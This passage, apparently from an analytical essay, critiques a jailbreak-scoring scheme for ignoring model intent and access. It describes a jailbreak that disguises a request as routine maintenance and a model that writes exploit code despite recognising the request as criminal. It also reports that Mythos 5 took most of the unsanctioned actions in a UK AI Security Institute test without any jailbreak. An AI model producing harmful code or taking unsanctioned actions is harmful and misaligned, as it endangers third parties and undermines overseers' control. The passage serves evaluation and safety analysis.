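None of the four criteria concerns what the model is trying to do. This is mostly right for decisions about misuse, because working exploit code can do the same damage whether the model wrote it willingly, reluctantly or because a false story deceived it. The attacker supplies the harmful aim, so the developer needs to know what the attacker gained and how many others could gain it too. The model's tendencies matter only when they change the result, for example if a jailbroken agent attacked more systems than its user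 asked it to.

The criteria also leave out how much access the model has. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft thinks people should judge a jailbreak by its consequences, such as whether it leads to unauthorised access or triggers automated actions. A technique that is harmless in a chat window could be disastrous in an agent that can reach a company's customer records.

The scores can be misleading about alignment in both directions. Suppose one jailbreak hides a request from the filters so well that the model takes it for routine maintenance, and another works even though the model has written in its reasoning that the request is criminal. If both produce the same code with the same effort, they get the same score, but the second is much more worrying evidence about the model's alignment, and would be more worrying even if its code were worthless and its score zero.

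Behaviour without a jailbreak is not scored. Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's July test without one. It shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which had just returned to the public with a better filter against the Amazon technique.
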